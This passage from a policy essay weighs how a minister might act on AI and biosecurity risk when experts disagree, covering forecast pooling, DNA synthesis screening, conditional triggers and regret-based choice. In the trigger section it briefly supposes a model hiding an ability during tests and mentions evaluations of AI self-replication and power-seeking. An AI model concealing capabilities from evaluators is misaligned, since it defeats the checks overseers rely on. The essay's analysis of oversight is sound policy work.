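The method depends on having test questions that resemble the real one. For existential catastrophe there are no past outcomes to score, and the obvious substitutes point in different directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts beat superforecasters on AI progress but not on green hydrogen. An analyst could favour either camp by choosing the test questions. The weights matter a great deal:

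| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The method is more promising for nearer and more ordinary questions. A health ministry could ask biologists to forecast the results of the next dozen laboratory trials, then weight their advice by how accurate their forecasts were. The ministry would learn which biologists understand how beginners perform in a laboratory, but not which of them understand terrorists.

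### When equally good judges disagree

In *Higher-order evidence, reliability, and peer disagreement*, D'Qrill considers a minister who receives different probabilities from a dozen experts and knows how reliable each expert is, but knows nothing else about the question. Even then, working out what she should believe is complicated, and real ministers rarely know how reliable their experts are.

Philosophers have mostly studied what the experts themselves should do when they disagree. They call two people peers if both have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On a conciliatory view, people who learn that a peer disagrees should become much less confident, and perhaps suspend judgement. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, neither should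 stay confident. He adds that neither may dismiss the other's answer just by pointing to the calculation in dispute. Adam Elga defended a version called the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's judgement as much weight as their own.

Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that splitting the difference makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have announced their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 per cent. Ruth reasons well and says 20, while Karl makes a mistake and says 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50, and Ruth's better reasoning makes no difference. Worse, if both had made Karl's mistake, they would have no disagreement to correct, and their shared error would seem reasonable. Kelly proposes instead that what people should believe depends on all their evidence, including both the original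 evidence and the fact that a peer judged it differently.

A conciliationist can reply that Ruth doesn't know she is the one who reasoned well, because Karl feels just as sure. This reply is strong for a restaurant bill, where the friends can only recalculate, but weaker for AI risk, where people can examine one another's arguments at length. Elga himself accepted that in messy moral and political disputes, people disagree about so many connected questions that they need not regard one another as peers. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had a somewhat similar disagreement. The concerned group thought it relevant that the arrival of people had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, while the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

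A minister who is not an expert has no estimate of her own, and most of her evidence is what the experts think, so even on Kelly's view she will often end up close to an average. But she can assess some of the original evidence without a biology degree. She can see that Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and that nine successes are too few to reveal a modest benefit. She can also find out whether ten experts rely on ten studies or on one. Where she can check such things, on Kelly's view she has good reason to adjust the weights.

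The minister should also ask experts for their estimates before they compromise with one another. If they had already moved their estimates toward the middle out of respect for each other, she would see agreement where there was none and would not know which questions to ask.

### What a single figure hides

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The arithmetic mean is about 10 per cent, as it would be if everyone had given that estimate, but the two situations call for different research. There may be little to investigate when everyone agrees, whereas with estimates this far apart, finding out who is right could change the decision. The minister would also need to know the reasons for the estimates, because the groups wanted to learn different things. The concerned group's most informative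 questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so research on one group's questions would often do little to change the other's mind.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, raises a deeper objection to each expert's probability as well as to the average: a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines a die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side and at most four have stars, so the probability of rolling a star is between one in six, which he calls Belief, and four in six, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two measures ignorance. Someone who guesses that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability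 at one in three, a single number that does not show this gap.

On this approach, an estimate of 25 per cent could mean that an expert has strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, or that the expert has almost no evidence either way. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 per cent, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against it.

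These questions are cheap and useful, but the new quantities are no easier to combine than probabilities. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the analyst does with the rest of their certainty, and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses when the experts conflict:

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
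|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice at it.

The objection is strongest against an average that appears alone. A minister's advisers could instead report the median estimates of the risk by 2100, 20 per cent for the concerned group and 0.12 per cent for the sceptics, and say that weighting them equally gives about 10 per cent with an arithmetic mean and 1.7 per cent with a geometric mean of the odds. They could add that the concerned group expects AI to replace people as the main force in the world within decades, while the sceptics expect that to take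 centuries. The minister could then see what she would have to believe to accept either group's estimate.

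## Choosing policies when the estimates stay apart

A minister who understands both groups' reasoning may still not know which to believe. The usual way to compare policies is to weight each outcome by its probability, but she has no agreed probability to use. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, described the same problem in climate policy, where studies rarely agree on how likely different outcomes are. Even without an agreed probability, people can sometimes agree on a policy.

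### A measure that suits different views

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Under DNA synthesis screening, the company first checks whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer is legitimate. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organise, calls on US legislators to make these checks compulsory. Those who signed it include the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to be a normal technology. The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

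Righetti's figures show how that is possible. He put expected deaths from lone attackers at about 2,000 a year today, and at 14,000 if AI passed his two thresholds. If worldwide screening prevented a tenth of these deaths, it would be worth $1.7 billion a year today and almost $12 billion with the more capable AI, at his valuation of about $8 million a death. Someone who accepts the figure for today but doubts that AI will ever add to it should still support any such scheme that costs less than $1.7 billion a year. The cost may well be low. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists several free screening tools and reports that many companies in the industry want a mandate.

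On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal funding for the life sciences must use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these duties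 fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on AI developers, so officials can enforce the policy without deciding how dangerous AI models are.

The main objection to looking for common ground is that a measure everyone supports may be too weak for the danger some of them fear. The US policy on synthetic DNA, for example, does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) reports other gaps that biosecurity experts described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who signed the letter and welcomed the policy, warned that an attacker could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the new rules do not cover machines already in use and that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic. NIST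 has also warned that current screening tools could miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

Even an ambitious screening programme would leave gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, up to 28 per cent of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers those are.

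Agreement may also come easily because the measure costs its supporters little. AI companies do not have to screen anything, and large DNA suppliers that already screen would gain if a rule made their rivals bear the same expense. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks. AEI argues that uniform standards would help prevent it.

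A similar approach works for some broader AI policies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people on both sides of that dispute supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, as steps that make sense in any future. The approach works less well for drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that drastic interventions meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The two sides may have no common ground on such measures, because they disagree about more than how much of the same policy to adopt.

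### Agreeing in advance what would trigger action

People who disagree about whether to act now may still agree on what should make them act later. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic saw a 1 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant a 25 per cent chance, that testers such as METR would find by the end of 2030 that AI can spread and survive on its own. If a law committed the government to spending £1 billion on safeguards after such a finding, the sceptic would expect it to cost £10 million on average, and the concerned participant would expect £250 million. The sceptic would have little reason to oppose the law, because they think the government would probably never have to spend the money.

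The "if-then" strategy that the National Academies recommended for biological design tools works similarly. For instance, if researchers linked viruses' family trees to good records of how outbreaks spread, US agencies would check whether new models could use the data to design a more transmissible virus. Most of the committee's examples lead only to closer monitoring or another assessment. AI companies' frameworks usually go further, because a model that reaches a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also recommends conditional controls for governments, because they cannot rely on a single forecast of progress up to 2030.

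The trigger may come too late. Suppose that a model able to do a working year's task, about 2,000 hours, would be dangerous without a safeguard that takes a year to build. Testers examine models every six months, so a model could pass the trigger just after one round of tests and go unnoticed until the next. In the worst case, the safeguard would be ready 18 months after the model passed the trigger. METR's task time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. To leave enough time, the trigger would have to be about 60 hours. The best public models have already reached 27 hours and at that rate would pass 60 in about four months.

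With a trigger that early, the conditional promise is nearly a decision to act now, and the sceptic may no longer see it as a small concession. The government could instead build the safeguard in advance and switch it on only when necessary. The worst-case delay would then be six months, and the trigger could rise to about 630 hours, but someone would have to pay to build the safeguard before knowing whether it was needed.

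These calculations assume steady growth. If an ability appears suddenly, or a model hides it during tests, a trigger based on the earlier trend can't guarantee enough time. People may also fail to respond when a condition is met. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists years before most forecasters expected, but later estimates of epidemic risk hardly changed. Companies can also rewrite promises they made to themselves, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A conditional commitment is more reliable if an outsider decides whether the condition has been met and the law requires the response.

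### Choosing the policy with the smallest regret

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where nobody can make a trustworthy forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts run several policies through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails, revise the policies and test them again. They want a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures.

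Lempert and Collins (2007) tried the approach on a simulated lake in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*. Pollution beyond some unknown level would fill the lake with algae, perhaps permanently. They compared three versions of robustness with a precautionary policy and with the policy that had the best average result, and found that the three versions favoured similar policies. They concluded that a robust policy could be preferable to the one with the best average if the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough different policies to choose from.

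An example shows how the two methods can lead to different choices. The minister can wait, require DNA screening and regular monitoring of AI models, or license every powerful model. The table gives invented figures, in billions of pounds, for the total cost of each policy, including any harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Slight danger | Moderate danger | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
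| Screen and monitor | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| License | 25 | 25 | 30 |

The regret of a policy in a given scenario is how much more it costs than the best policy for that scenario. If the danger is severe, licensing costs least, at £30 billion, so waiting has a regret of £70 billion. The last column of the next table gives the average cost for someone who puts the chances of slight, moderate and severe danger at 90, 8 and 2 per cent.

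| Policy | Regret if slight | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Largest regret | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 70 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Screen and monitor | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| License | 25 | 17 | 0 | 25 | 25.1 |

Waiting has the lowest average cost, but screening and monitoring has by far the lowest maximum regret. It costs about £1.4 billion more on average than waiting but reduces the worst possible cost from £100 billion to £40 billion. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as this kind of trade, accepting slightly worse average performance for much better results in the worst cases.

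The minister can also calculate how probable the severe scenario would have to be for each policy to have the lowest average cost. If she leaves out the moderate scenario for simplicity, waiting is cheapest below about 6 per cent, screening and monitoring between 6 and 68 per cent, and licensing above that. Her advisers then need to agree only on which range the probability falls in, though they may not manage even that. If the adversarial collaboration's estimates applied to this scenario, the concerned group's 20 per cent would favour screening and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would favour waiting. The two pooled figures, 10 and 1.7 per cent, would split the same way.

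Minimising the largest regret avoids probabilities, but this is also its main weakness, because whoever lists the scenarios can decide the result. Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario, in which waiting costs £1,000 billion, screening and monitoring £900 billion and licensing £100 billion. The largest regret from screening is now £800 billion, so the rule now favours licensing, although nobody has offered evidence that the new scenario is likely.

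Analysts can reduce this problem by counting failures instead. If any regret above £15 billion counts as a failure, screening and monitoring fails in none of the original three scenarios and in one of the four once the fourth is added. Waiting and licensing each fail in two of the four. But counting gives an £800 billion regret the same weight as a £17 billion one, which may be a poor way to think about a catastrophe.

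The method also needs a believable model of how policies affect outcomes. Lempert could test climate policies against 1,611 simulated futures because economists had decades of data on energy and growth. Nobody has a comparable model of advanced AI, so an analyst could run thousands of scenarios and still leave out the one that happens. Exercises with people may reveal some omissions. Girven reports that a RAND team has run two-hour crisis simulations 52 times to see what officials and others would do if AI developed faster than governments were ready for. The team was looking for missing plans and abilities, not trying to predict a crisis.

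### Paying to find out

The minister could instead delay the choice and pay for research. The value of information is how much knowing more would improve her decision, on average. In the example, if she could learn the true scenario in advance, she would choose the best policy each time, at an average cost of about £1.2 billion. Without that knowledge, the lowest average cost is £3.6 billion, so a perfect study would be worth up to £2.4 billion to her. A more worried colleague, who puts the chances of the three scenarios at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, would pay up to £4 billion. They disagree about the risk, but both should buy a perfect study that costs £1 billion.

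No real study is perfect, and many would make no difference to the decision. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to detect a modest benefit from AI. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success would need roughly 600 to 800 people, four to five times as many as theirs. If DNA screening is worth its cost whatever such a trial finds, the minister shouldn't commission one to decide about screening, though the result might still change her mind about licensing.

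She also has to consider whether the trial's results will arrive in time. Hong and colleagues published about eight months after the models they tested were released, and a larger trial could take longer. Reassuring results go out of date sooner than alarming ones, so the trial is more useful to a minister who is inclined to wait but would act on bad news than to one who hopes good news will let her relax the rules.

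Testing the DNA suppliers would probably be cheaper and quicker. Investigators could send them disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many got through. If too many did, the government would know what to fix. NIST is to run such tests under the new policy, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, another signatory of the letter, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

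Research is less likely to settle the wider dispute about AI. Even the best question found in the adversarial collaboration would close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair of participants. The two sides in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* said they were working together on measurements that would show early which side's predictions were coming true. If they succeed, neither side could easily dismiss the results. Until then, asking for more research may in practice mean deciding to wait, and those who ask for it should defend that decision. Some research is also dangerous in itself, because having AI try to design a worse virus is the surest way to find out whether it can.

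### Precaution, early rules and mistakes people can undo

The case for precaution is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A company that holds back an open-weight model today can still release it next year, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A government that waits for a pandemic to prove that AI can help cause one will act too late to protect the victims. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument for caution about artificial general intelligence, since nobody knows whether people could control it or survive its arrival.

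Governments are also slow to act. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since then as a series of reactive steps. The new screening policy will take full effect 25 years after the 2002 demonstration. If governments have only three years to act after the next warning, one that waits for conclusive evidence before it begins will probably be late.

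The case against costly early rules also involves irreversible losses. The developers of AlphaFold 3 had planned to block its use for designing certain viral sequences, which at first shut out expert researchers who wanted to develop an mpox vaccine. They got access after several weeks, but in an epidemic a delay like that could lead to deaths. The National Academies point out that in early 2020 scientists waited about six weeks for the structure of the Covid-19 virus's spike protein, whereas AI could now predict a similar structure in hours. Rules that slow the development of such tools may do harm that is hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients a missing vaccine would have saved.

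Early rules may also target the wrong tools. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a post from the University of Virginia, argues that restricting biological AI tools because of speculative future misuse would be scientifically and economically counterproductive, and that officials should watch for specific warning signs instead. A rule written for the tools of 2024 might burden vaccine designers and do nothing about a chatbot that coaches a beginner. Once companies have paid to comply, some may defend the rule because it keeps out competitors.

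Both arguments favour steps that people can undo, though almost every step has some cost that they can't recover:

| Step | Can people undo it? | What they can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back an open-weight model | Yes, by releasing it later | Months of research and use |
| Releasing an open-weight model | No | Control over the copies |
| Publishing data that links viral genes to virulence | No | Control over who trains on it |
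| Requiring screening by executive policy | Yes, fairly easily | Money spent on compliance |
| Requiring screening by law | Yes, but only with another law | Money spent on compliance |
| Pausing the development of advanced AI | Yes | Time, and perhaps a lead over less careful rivals |

The table helps most when the irreversible losses on the two sides differ greatly. Waiting three months to publish a dangerous dataset does little harm compared with publishing it by mistake. A long pause in AI development is harder to judge, because a government can lift it at any time but can't recover the medical progress lost in the meantime. Someone who expects rapid benefits from AI will consider that loss very large. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster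 whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than race or slow down.

Rules that are easy to reverse have a drawback, because a government may withdraw a good one. The United States introduced an earlier screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department. The replacement came 18 months later, well over a year past the order's deadline, and a future administration can revise it too. NTI wants Congress to require screening of all suppliers by law and to have the Commerce Department review the detailed rules every two years. A new president could not then drop the requirement alone, but officials could still correct rules that proved too strict or too weak.
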